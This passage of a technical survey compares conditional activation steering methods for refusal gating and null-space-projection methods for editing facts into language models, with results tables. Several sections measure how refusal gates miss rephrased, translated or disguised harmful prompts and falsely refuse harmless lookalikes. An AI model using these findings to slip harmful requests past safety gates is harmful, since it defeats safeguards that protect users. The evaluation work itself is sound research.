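In the worst failure on record, CAST reduced three chat models' scores to 0% on two sets of maths problems, far more damage than a 2% false-alarm rate would cause. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST as a baseline for its own steering method, using 100 primary-school word problems from GSM8K and 100 competition problems from MATH500. Without steering, the models solved 79 to 96% of the GSM8K problems and 44 to 67% of the MATH500 problems.

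The same gated models still answered 76 to 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. This was 2 to 6 percentage points less than without steering. Sheng and colleagues conclude that CAST misclassified the maths problems as malicious prompts. For Llama 3.1, they plotted the quantity that CAST compares with its threshold, and most maths problems fell on the side where the gate opens.

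False alarms probably don't fully explain why CAST left no correct answers. For that to happen, the gate must have opened on almost every problem. But when Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to every prompt, Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K questions and 37% of the MATH500 ones. The vector in their CAST set-up, or its strength, therefore seems to have been unusually destructive on these prompts. In the other two models, adding their own vector to every prompt also cut the maths scores to 2% or less.

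These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, where one gated model refused 2.2% of harmless prompts (1.8 to 6.8% across all seven), but the tests were very different. Lee and colleagues drew their harmless test prompts from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples for the condition vector. They counted refusals, whereas Sheng and colleagues counted correct answers, so a garbled solution would also count as a failure. The models were different too.

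The CAST baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Sheng and colleagues were proposing a competing method, they describe their CAST settings only briefly, and CAST is very sensitive to its settings. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions much closer to Alpaca, their CAST-gated models won only 25 to 31% of comparisons, where the unsteered models score 50%. This suggests that the gate or vector was badly set, and not just that the gate had a blind spot for mathematics.

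Two other groups ran CAST without seeing a collapse, though neither used free-form maths problems. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found MMLU accuracy within 2 percentage points of the unsteered models, but they had chosen settings to keep the MMLU loss within 3%, so their figures could not have shown a collapse. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 0.07 to 3.44 points on four models. Testers often score MMLU from the probabilities of the answer letters, which can miss refusals. CAST did fail completely on maths in one set-up, but nobody has shown that this is typical.

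### Why errors depend on the contrast data

A condition vector separates the two sets of examples used to build it, but its construction doesn't determine where other inputs will fall. CAST's harmfulness vector, for example, is built from harmful requests and everyday instructions, so a competition maths problem, which resembles neither, could fall on either side.

The direction of the comparison could make this worse. In Sheng and colleagues' run on Llama, the gate opened when an input's similarity to the condition vector was low. Unrelated text can also have low similarity, so such a gate may open on unfamiliar inputs by default.

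CAST isolated a topic more easily the further its meaning was from the other topics. For each topic condition, Lee and colleagues used all the other categories as negative examples, 3,500 prompts in total, which included prompts just outside the topic's boundary. The negative examples for the harmfulness condition included no such close cases. CAST's performance levelled off quickly as the sample grew, so adding more examples of the same kind helps little. Lee and colleagues suggest that how well the examples represent the concept matters more than their number.

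Distance in meaning does not protect every input, though. Maths is further from crime than a question about killing a process is, yet maths was what failed in Sheng and colleagues' test. A gap in the examples does not always cause failure either. Sheng and colleagues' own method had 900 maths problems among its harmless examples, and removing them lowered its maths scores by at most 4 points.

### Rephrased, translated and longer inputs

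Canesse and colleagues provide the most direct test of how a gate handles changed inputs. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. A language model then wrote 19 variants of each prompt, consisting of ten paraphrases, French and Spanish translations, and versions with altered punctuation, case or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless lookalikes, five with the same structure as the harmful prompt and five that reused its key words. The researchers later added Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model.

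Their version of CAST and their constant steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength, so the difference between the two comes from the gate. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The harmful prompts include the originals and their variants.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: ungated | Harmful: gated | Lookalikes: unsteered | Lookalikes: ungated | Lookalikes: gated |
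|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 0.8 | 36.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 1.2 | 71.6 | 23.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 | 62.5 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

In the four smaller models, the gate removed 47 to 78% of the extra refusals of harmless lookalikes. It had removed at least 93% in Lee and colleagues' test on ordinary Alpaca prompts. On Llama 4 Scout, it prevented almost no false refusals and reduced the intended effect by 18 points. General capability scores barely reflected the false refusals. On Llama 3.1, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.07 points while refusals of lookalikes rose by 26 points.

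Llama 3.1's false alarms were mostly on harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, while Gemma's were mostly on those that shared its words. Canesse and colleagues again used Alpaca prompts as the harmless examples for the condition vector, so the vector could easily pick up wording and structure that are common in harmful requests but not harmful in themselves.

The harmful score pools all the variants, so it doesn't show whether translations cause more misses than spelling errors. Canesse and colleagues also repeated the test with lookalikes and variants written by GPT-4o. They consider the differences marginal, but averaged over the four smaller models, CAST's refusals of lookalikes rose from 19.7% to 26.1%, while those of the other three steering methods changed by 2 points or less.

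Misses also depend on how a harmful request is disguised. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on their Qwen model, refusal rates ranged from 25% to 100% across seven families of disguised requests. In the worst case, the rate was the same as without steering, so the gate may never have opened for those requests.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studies probes like those in DSAS and reports an average AUROC of about 0.916 on its test datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. AUROC is the probability that a random intended input scores higher than a random unintended one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 89% of intended inputs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, much like the gate in the example above. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.916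 catches only about 46%. The probes often raised false alarms on very short messages such as "What's the schedule?" and missed cases where the stakes depended on how a company was using the model.

Long inputs can also be difficult. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct transferred poorly to new kinds of data, especially for long answers. Probes trained on the new data could still perform well, because the information remained in the activations even though its relation to correctness had changed. A gate that fails on a new kind of input may therefore need new training examples rather than a different model.

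*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large shift in the activation at the misspelt token, but the shift fades quickly over the following tokens. A gate that reads a single token is therefore more vulnerable to typos than one that averages over the prompt. Differences in batch size and numerical precision matter much less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), they changed fewer than one in 1,000 of the probe's verdicts on prompts. During generation, they could change which words the model wrote, which sometimes changed the verdict too. Overall accuracy hid much of this because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

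Some detectors still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model had mixed up which item in its prompt belonged with which, and to trigger a correction. When the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing items changed, the probe was still a better guide to errors than the model's own confidence in all six models tested, without retraining. With two changes at once, this held for five of the six. But that task is much narrower and better defined than recognising harm.

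### When a soft gate is unsure

A soft gate like the one in DSAS steers at about half strength when its probe's classification is uncertain. This makes errors in these cases less harmful, since a miss keeps some of the intended effect and a false alarm does less damage. But the effect of steering isn't necessarily proportional to its strength. A refusal vector applied at half strength might change nothing or might cause a full refusal.

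A drawback of softer control is that more inputs receive some steering. Canesse and colleagues also tested AdaSteer, which computes a continuous steering strength for each prompt. Averaged over the four smaller models, AdaSteer refused more harmful prompts than CAST (85.3% vs. 72.5%) and fewer lookalikes (16.9% vs. 19.7%). But it lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 6.0 points, compared with 1.3 for CAST. AdaSteer also uses different steering vectors, so not all of the difference comes from the softer control.

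Direct comparisons of CAST and DSAS are mixed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who developed DSAS, found that CAST lowered toxicity in Gemma 2 only to 14.1%, while a plain steering vector with DSAS lowered it to 3.5%. In Fereidouni and colleagues' toxicity tests, the two gates performed about equally.

When its probe is useless, DSAS reverts to ordinary steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since the intended effect survives, but it defeats confinement because the steering then applies to every input. They offer two remedies. One switches steering off in layers where the probe's accuracy is too low, with a cutoff of 75% in their banana experiment. The other multiplies the gate by 2A − 1, where A is the probe's accuracy on held-out training examples, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. A probe at chance then produces no steering,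 and one that is right 75% of the time produces at most half the full steering. In their tests, this scaling gave about the same trade-off as a fixed cutoff but needed a higher overall strength.

Both remedies measure accuracy on the kind of data that trained the probe, so neither can detect an unfamiliar input in use. Dalili and colleagues' gate does check for this, and weakens steering when a prompt is far from its examples. The gate can still work on some new inputs of the intended kind, since their method, when fitted on one truthfulness benchmark, also improved answers on two other sets of factual questions.

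## How does a null-space projection shield other knowledge from an edit?

A null-space projection constrains a weight edit in advance so that the edited matrix still gives its old output for every key in a reference set. The edited matrix then runs on all inputs, without a detector. AlphaEdit, the best-known method of this kind, builds on an older procedure that treats inserting facts as a least-squares problem.

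### Editing as least squares

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME from editing one fact at a time to editing thousands at once. Its method, MEMIT, needs a key and a target value for each fact.

Suppose the new fact is that Michael Jordan plays baseball instead of basketball. As in ROME, the key comes from the last token of the subject's name. The key depends slightly on the text before the name, so MEMIT averages it over several random openings. To find the target value, MEMIT adds an adjustable vector to the activation at that token and tunes the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "baseball" a high probability.

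MEMIT divides the change among several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It edits layer 3 first, with a target of one sixth of the change. It then runs the model again and edits layer 4, with a target of one fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way up to layer 8, where the target is all of the rest.

Within one layer, let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ their target values. Let the columns of K₀ be the preserved keys, for which the output should stay as it was. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimises

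‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the change on the preserved keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the target values and the current outputs. The solution is therefore

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ has to be a sample. The formula uses K₀ only through K₀K₀ᵀ, which MEMIT estimates by averaging kkᵀ over tokens of text and multiplying by a weight λ, typically 15,000.

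The inverse in this formula already partly confines the edit. K₀K₀ᵀ is large along directions that many preserved keys share, so its inverse is small there. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that such an update mostly avoids these directions and uses ones that few preserved keys share.

The price is a weaker edit. For a single new fact with key k, the formula delivers only a share of the wanted change,

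s / (1 + s), with s = kᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k

If s is 9, the edit delivers 90% of the change. Doubling λ halves s to 4.5, and the share falls to 82%.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT solve nearly the same problem, except that ROME requires the edited model to store the new fact exactly. MEMIT accepts small errors because thousands of exact requirements could conflict or badly damage the model. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE into GPT-J in a single update, with 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalization. When they inserted the same facts one after another with ROME, final efficacy was 21.0%.

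MEMIT's penalty keeps the change on preserved keys small but rarely makes it zero, so the changes can add up over successive batches of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe a drift in unrelated behaviour that grows with the number of edits and eventually becomes catastrophic.

### From a penalty to a constraint

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in October 2024, replaces the penalty with a requirement:

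ΔK₀ = 0

If it holds, the preserved keys produce the same outputs as before, however large Δ is. Every row of Δ then has to be perpendicular to every preserved key. The directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys form a null space. To keep an update inside it, AlphaEdit writes Δ as DP, where D can be any matrix and P is a projection with PK₀ = 0. (Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer applies the same device to activations.)

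Computing P from K₀ directly is impractical. Verma and colleagues sampled about 400,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, whose keys have 14,336 entries, so K₀ would hold about 5.7 billion numbers. K₀K₀ᵀ holds about 206 million, regardless of the size of the sample. *EvoEdit* (2025), a later method in the same family, uses the fact that both matrices have the same null space, which takes two steps to prove:

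- If a direction x is perpendicular to every preserved key, then xᵀK₀ = 0, and so xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0.
- If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = 0. But xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx is ‖K₀ᵀx‖², a sum of squares, so each dot product between x and a preserved key must be zero.

An eigendecomposition of K₀K₀ᵀ then yields 14,336 mutually perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue. If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over tokens, the eigenvalue is the mean squared component of the preserved keys along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key uses the direction at all. With the free directions as the columns of a matrix U₀,

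P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps its components along the free directions and deletes the others.

Real text uses every direction at least slightly. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector, and a strict projection would forbid every edit. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.02. For an averaged K₀K₀ᵀ, like the one Verma and colleagues used, the preserved keys then have a typical component of less than about 0.14 along that direction. Because PK₀ is close to zero but not exactly zero, each edit still changes the preserved outputs slightly, and Liu and colleagues found that these changes accumulate.

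With P in hand, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖² + μ‖DP‖²

The columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits, which the projection itself doesn't cover, since AlphaEdit computes P once, before editing starts. The last term, a ridge penalty with μ set to 10, limits the size of the update. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, gives

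Δ = DP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + μI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Without the ridge term there would usually be no inverse to take, because P has wiped out some directions.

MEMIT's penalty per squared unit of movement is 15,000 times the direction's eigenvalue, or 300 for an eigenvalue of 0.02. AlphaEdit forbids movement along directions with eigenvalues above its cut-off of 0.02, and applies a penalty of only 10 below it. AlphaEdit is therefore stricter than MEMIT for directions above the cut-off, but more permissive for those with eigenvalues between roughly 0.0007 and 0.02.

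### An example in three dimensions

Suppose keys have three entries and the matrix has a single output, so W and Δ are each a row of three numbers. The reference set contains one key, (1, 0, 0). The key to edit is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its output should rise by 1.

Without a projection, the smallest update that does this is (0.6, 0.8, 0), since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. It also raises the output for the preserved key by 0.6.

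The projection sets the first entry of any row to zero, so Δ must have the form (0, b, c). The smallest such row that still makes the edit is (0, 1.25, 0), because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The preserved output doesn't change, but the update is longer than it would be without the projection, because only part of the edit key contributes to the edit.

The table gives the change in output under each update, including for two keys that are in neither the edit nor the reference set.

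| Key | Change with (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Change with (0, 1.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved: (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unlisted: (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Unlisted: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 |

The projection protects keys in the reference set, but it can worsen spill onto other keys. The unlisted key (0, 0.6, 0.8) has no component along the preserved direction, so the projection doesn't shield it and the longer update affects it more. The other unlisted key overlaps with the edit key only along the preserved direction, so the projection protects it too.

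Whether a projection reduces spill overall therefore depends on which inputs the model receives. For keys pointing in random directions, the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the update, and would be 56% larger with the projection. Keys from ordinary text lie mostly along the directions that the reference set fills, provided that the set resembles the text, and for them the projection should help. The inputs most at risk resemble the edited subject in ways that the reference set doesn't. If the keys for Kobe Bryant and Michael Jordan share a component that is rare in the reference set, the projection leaves that component in place and may increase the update along it.

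Even for listed keys, the projection protects each token separately. Later layers pass information between tokens, so the model's output for a text stays exactly the same only if the edit leaves the edited layer's output unchanged at every token. A sentence of otherwise common words can therefore change if it mentions Michael Jordan.

MEMIT's penalty would also lead to (0, 1.25, 0) in this example, since that update brings both terms of its objective to zero. The two methods differ when the preserved keys use every direction to some degree, as real keys do. MEMIT then penalizes changes along each direction according to that direction's eigenvalue, whereas AlphaEdit either blocks changes along a direction or ignores how heavily the preserved keys use it.

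AlphaEdit applies the projection while solving for the update. Verma and colleagues write AlphaEdit as MEMIT's finished update multiplied by P, which is a different calculation. Projecting the finished update (0.6, 0.8, 0) would give (0, 0.8, 0), which raises the edited output by only 0.64. Solving inside the free space makes up for what the projection removes, but it requires a longer update.

### Keys that cannot be edited

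If the key to edit were (1, 0, 0) itself, no projected update could change its output. For such a key Pk is zero, so

Δk = DPk = 0

whatever D is. This applies to every key inside the preserved directions, including keys that are not in the reference set. If the reference set held both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the edit key (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be a combination of the two. Nobody would have listed it, but it would be impossible to edit.

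Each preserved key that isn't a combination of the others uses up one more direction. Each key has 14,336 entries, so 14,336 such keys leave no room for any edit, and a sample of ordinary text contains far more keys than that. The cut-off keeps most of the space open to edits by leaving unprotected the directions that the sample uses only a little. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen directions exceed the cut-off on Llama 3 8B. They also found that a lower cut-off, which protects more directions, improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization.

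Keys that lie almost inside the preserved directions are a more practical problem. Suppose (1, 0, 0) is again the only preserved key and the key to edit is (0.995, 0.1, 0). The projection reduces this key to (0, 0.1, 0), so the smallest update that makes the full change is (0, 10, 0). The preserved key's output doesn't change, but the output for the unlisted key (0, 0.6, 0.8) changes by 6. Without the projection, the smallest update would change that output by 0.06.

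The ridge term prevents such enormous updates. For one fact with no earlier edits, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (μ + ‖Pk‖²)

where r is the wanted change, and the share of that change that the edit delivers is

‖Pk‖² / (μ + ‖Pk‖²)

A ridge of 0.16 suits the scale of this example. For the original edit key, ‖Pk‖² is 0.64, so the update becomes (0, 1, 0) and delivers 80% of the change. The spill on (0, 0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.75 to 0.6. For the nearly protected key, ‖Pk‖² is 0.01, and the update shrinks from (0, 10, 0) to about (0, 0.59, 0). The spill is now modest, but the edit fails because the update delivers only 6% of the change.

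Verma and colleagues make the same point about real models, where the projection weakens an edit most when its key has a large component along the directions that existing keys fill. The projection alone would therefore preserve the reference set but disturb unlisted inputs, and the ridge reduces that disturbance while also weakening the intended effect.

### The original experiments

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They made 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100, each applied on top of the earlier ones. The table gives each model's CounterFact scores after the last batch. The scores before editing are from Suresh and Hariharan, who repeated the experiments with the released code.

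| CounterFact, before → after 2,000 edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 → 99.5 | 24.5 → 94.0 | 78.1 → 66.4 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 → 99.8 | 18.1 → 96.4 | 83.4 → 75.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7.8 → 98.9 | 10.6 → 94.2 | 89.5 → 67.9 |

Almost all the edits succeeded, and they carried over to paraphrased prompts, but specificity fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. That score is measured on prompts about subjects similar to the edited ones, which a projection built from general text protects least. On zsRE, after the same number of edits, efficacy was 94 to 100% and specificity rose by less than one point, but specificity on that benchmark hardly changes even when a model is damaged.

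Generalization here covers only rewordings in the same language. When Verma and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change facts in Llama 3.1 8B with English prompts, efficacy on CounterFact was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but only 54 to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. This is partly because the keys differ between languages. Under every editing method they tried, less than 8% of an update's effect reached the Hindi or Urdu key for the same subject. The bigger obstacle was that editing in those languages required a change in a different direction than in English.

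Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT and several other editors. They reported that adding the projection improved most editors of this kind by an average of 36.4%. They also gave the edited models six tests of general ability, such as judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and answering MMLU questions. AlphaEdit's scores stayed largely unchanged through 3,000 edits, while those of MEMIT and the other earlier methods abruptly fell to near zero.

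Yang and colleagues later compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit on three models, also with successive edits from CounterFact.

| MEMIT → AlphaEdit | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 48.0 → 99.8 | 47.6 → 90.2 | 52.5 → 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 64.2 → 100.0 | 62.4 → 64.2 | 55.9 → 66.4 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 71.4 → 99.5 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 55.5 → 72.8 |

MEMIT's scores on Llama are all close to 50%, which is what random guessing between the two answers would give. MEMIT had apparently damaged this model so badly that almost any working method would look good by comparison. On Qwen, which MEMIT had damaged less, AlphaEdit improved generalization by less than two points.

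None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the projection, because AlphaEdit's objective also penalizes disturbing earlier edits and making large updates. The original MEMIT objective has neither penalty. Yang and colleagues attribute most of AlphaEdit's protection to the limit on update size.

### Repeating and extending the experiments

When Suresh and Hariharan repeated Fang and colleagues' experiments, their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores were within 1.1 percentage points of the originals on CounterFact and within 2.2 points on zsRE. They couldn't reproduce the reported quality of the edited models' writing. On Llama 3, they got 3.4 on a score for how well generated text matches reference text about the new fact, while Fang and colleagues had reported 32.4.

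The edited models wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the released text-generation code, which could misalign prompts of different lengths. Switching to a standard generator and running one prompt at a time seemed to fix the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. Either the edits damage fluency in a way that comparing the probabilities of two answers can't detect, or the code has another fault.

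They also tried AlphaEdit on five newer models. It worked well on Qwen 2.5 3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell by only 4 points, and fairly well on two small Llama 3.2 models. It failed on Gemma 2 2B, where efficacy was 45.3% on CounterFact and 0.4% on zsRE. This is probably because Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the activation, while the editing procedure assumes that the change passes through unaltered.

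Efficacy on Phi-3 was also low, at 48.9%, but this is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. The unedited model already scored between 45 and 54% on all three measures, close to random choice, so the test probably didn't measure the model's knowledge properly.

Tests with more edits than the original experiments revealed a limit. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48 to 49% on all four models tested, and generalization and specificity were also close to 50%. At 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3, but had not recovered on the other two models. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. Llama 3's score on MMLU, one of the general-ability tests, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end.

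They suggest that successive edits may fill up the null space. This is algebraically possible, since each new fact the model must keep takes up room that later edits could have used. But AlphaEdit never removes the keys of earlier edits from the free space. It only penalises changes to them, so later batches can still overwrite earlier ones, and every batch adds to the leakage from the cut-off.

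## Is it the projection that protects?

AlphaEdit combines its projection with ridge regularization and a penalty on changes to earlier edits. Two groups separated the effects of these three components in 2026, and both found that the projection contributes much less than the theory predicts.

### Leakage through an approximate null space

Liu and colleagues, who introduced BetaEdit in May 2026, measured how far AlphaEdit departs from its own requirement that ΔK₀ = 0. They define leakage as

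‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where V₀ holds the original outputs for the preserved keys and Δ is the sum of all edits so far. Because WK₀ equals V₀, leakage is simply the size of ΔK₀.

On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew over 2,000 CounterFact edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT has no projection. The cause is the projection's cut-off, which allows movement along directions where the preserved keys have small components. AlphaEdit penalises movement along many of these directions less than MEMIT does.

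BetaEdit keeps the projection and restores MEMIT's penalty inside it:

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖DPK₀‖²

With an exact null space, the second term would always be zero. With an approximate one, it limits what leaks through. BetaEdit also counts the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ, as knowledge to preserve, and combines everything it protects in one matrix:

C = λK₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ

The update is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(μI + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹

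which is AlphaEdit's formula with the λK₀K₀ᵀ term added. The last repair concerns P, which BetaEdit recomputes from C after every 1,000 edits, so the directions that earlier edits occupy leave the free space.

Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time, which is harder than AlphaEdit's usual batches of 100. They also scored strictly, counting an edit as a success only if the new answer became the model's most likely one. They added a penalty on changes to earlier edits to MEMIT, so their version differs from AlphaEdit mainly in penalising changes to K₀ instead of using a projection and a ridge.

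| Efficacy after 10,000 single edits (%) | Qwen 3, 4B: CounterFact | Qwen 3, 4B: zsRE | GPT-J: CounterFact | GPT-J: zsRE | Llama 3, 8B: CounterFact | Llama 3, 8B: zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, earlier edits protected | 0.0 | 90.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.6 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 78.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 96.6 |

AlphaEdit's fixed projection lasted longer than MEMIT's penalty on GPT-J, but the penalty lasted longer on zsRE in the other two models. Of the eleven editors, only BetaEdit still worked in all six cases.

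Its edits were not well confined, though. On CounterFact, Llama correctly answered 21.8% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 edits. For Qwen, the share fell from 14.0% to 3.8%.

Liu and colleagues then removed one repair at a time. Without the restored penalty, or with a projector that never changed, efficacy after 10,000 edits was zero on Qwen and Llama for both sets of facts, and the two models' MMLU scores fell from 57–60% to 10%. On GPT-J, each removal lowered efficacy by only 2 to 5 points. The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. On Llama, a λ of 10 or less led to collapse within 5,000 CounterFact edits, while a λ of 10,000 kept specificity high but prevented some edits from taking effect.

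### Why earlier edits need protection

The refreshed projector is the better argument for projection. When Liu and colleagues added it to MEMIT and two related editors, all three kept working through 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J and Llama. The refresh adds protection for earlier edits, whose keys are known exactly, whereas only a sample of keys is available for general knowledge.

*EvoEdit* had already made a similar repair at lower cost. After each batch, it finds the directions that the new keys occupy within the free space, puts them in the columns of a matrix Q, and subtracts them from the projector:

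P' = P − QQᵀ

Without cut-offs, this leaves exactly the directions that neither K₀ nor any earlier edit uses, so later edits have less room. On Llama 3 8B, 10,000 edits with independent keys would use up about 70% of the 14,336 directions.

Protecting earlier edits also preserves unrelated abilities. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, in each of three models. Efficacy was 96 to 98% with a penalty on changes to earlier keys and zero without it. Llama's MMLU score was 59.8% with the penalty and 10% without it.

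Liu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about the total change in the weights. The keys of different facts overlap, so updates computed separately often change the weights in the same directions, and their sum grows quickly. Including the earlier keys in the inverse turns each new update away from directions already used. The total change is then always smaller, provided that the updates don't oppose one another. Doubling MEMIT's λ, or protecting the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of the edited ones, also slowed the growth but made the edits less successful.

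The benefit depends on the edits having fairly distinct keys. Liu and colleagues also tried taking the key from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject's name. Efficacy on Llama was then 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. They expect similar interference when several edits concern the same subject.

### Taking the projector out

In the October 2026 paper that introduced FisherEdit, Yang and colleagues removed AlphaEdit's projector and left the rest of the method unchanged. They compared the two versions on Llama 3 8B at many ridge strengths. The curves for efficacy, generalization and specificity almost coincided across most of the range.

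This may be because the projector P is almost the identity matrix, and multiplying by the identity changes nothing. In the edited layers of three models, the diagonal entries of P are close to one and the others are close to zero. That alone doesn't prove the projection unimportant, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison of scores, because the few dozen directions that P removes on Llama 3 8B are the ones the preserved keys use most and could make up a large part of each key.

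The ridge mattered far more. With the projector in place, raising the ridge strength μ from 0.00001 to 10 took all three scores from collapse to their normal level. At the lowest setting, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued. At 0.0001 their size occasionally spiked, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded. The exact strength made little difference between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores moved by at most 1.6 points in any of the three models. The ridge seems to work mainly by keeping the updates from growing out of control.

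A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem, since it makes the edits less successful. Yang and colleagues conclude that the removed directions also carry information the edits need.

This fits Verma and colleagues' argument that the projection weakens edits whose keys overlap with heavily used directions. They derived this from the formula and didn't measure it separately, and the effect isn't visible in their English results at the usual cut-off. On zsRE, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 75.6%, compared with 76.1% for ROME, which has no projection. A projection also can't fix the main obstacle they found in other languages, because it acts on keys and the obstacle was the direction of the values.

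### How the findings fit together

The two re-examinations, whose results appear to conflict, tested different changes to the projector over different numbers of edits. Yang and colleagues removed a fixed projector in runs of about 1,000 edits without much harm. Liu and colleagues tested whether refreshing the projector helps over 5,000 and 10,000 edits, and found that BetaEdit collapsed on two models when its projector stayed fixed.

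They agree about the fixed projector. It leaves nearly the whole space open, and that space isn't empty, so something else has to limit the changes within it. Both versions in Yang and colleagues' comparison kept the ridge and the penalty on changes to earlier edits, so their result shows that the projection adds little to those two, but doesn't show that the ridge alone would be enough. Liu and colleagues found zero efficacy when earlier edits weren't protected, which suggests that it wouldn't be, at least over a long run of edits.

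One comparison even counts against the fixed projector. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama, MEMIT with earlier edits protected had an efficacy of 87.1%. BetaEdit with a fixed projector had an efficacy of zero, although it also had a penalty on K₀ and protected earlier edits. The penalties may have differed in strength, so the projector may not have caused the difference.

Suresh and Hariharan's June 2026 reproduction can't show whether the projection is what protects the model, because they compared models before and after editing but never tested AlphaEdit without the projector. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores on the original three models but found that its protection weakened in longer runs.

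They also added tests that Fang and colleagues hadn't used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 8B's score started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama's score on XSTest also held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply.

Liu and colleagues did not see the collapse and recovery that Suresh and Hariharan reported for GPT-J. They tested AlphaEdit on the same model with a stricter measure, making edits one at a time, and found an efficacy of 95.9% at 5,000 edits and 82.6% at 10,000. This makes it more likely that Suresh and Hariharan's test at 5,000 edits was faulty, though the different batch sizes could also have affected the results.

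### Penalising each weight by its importance

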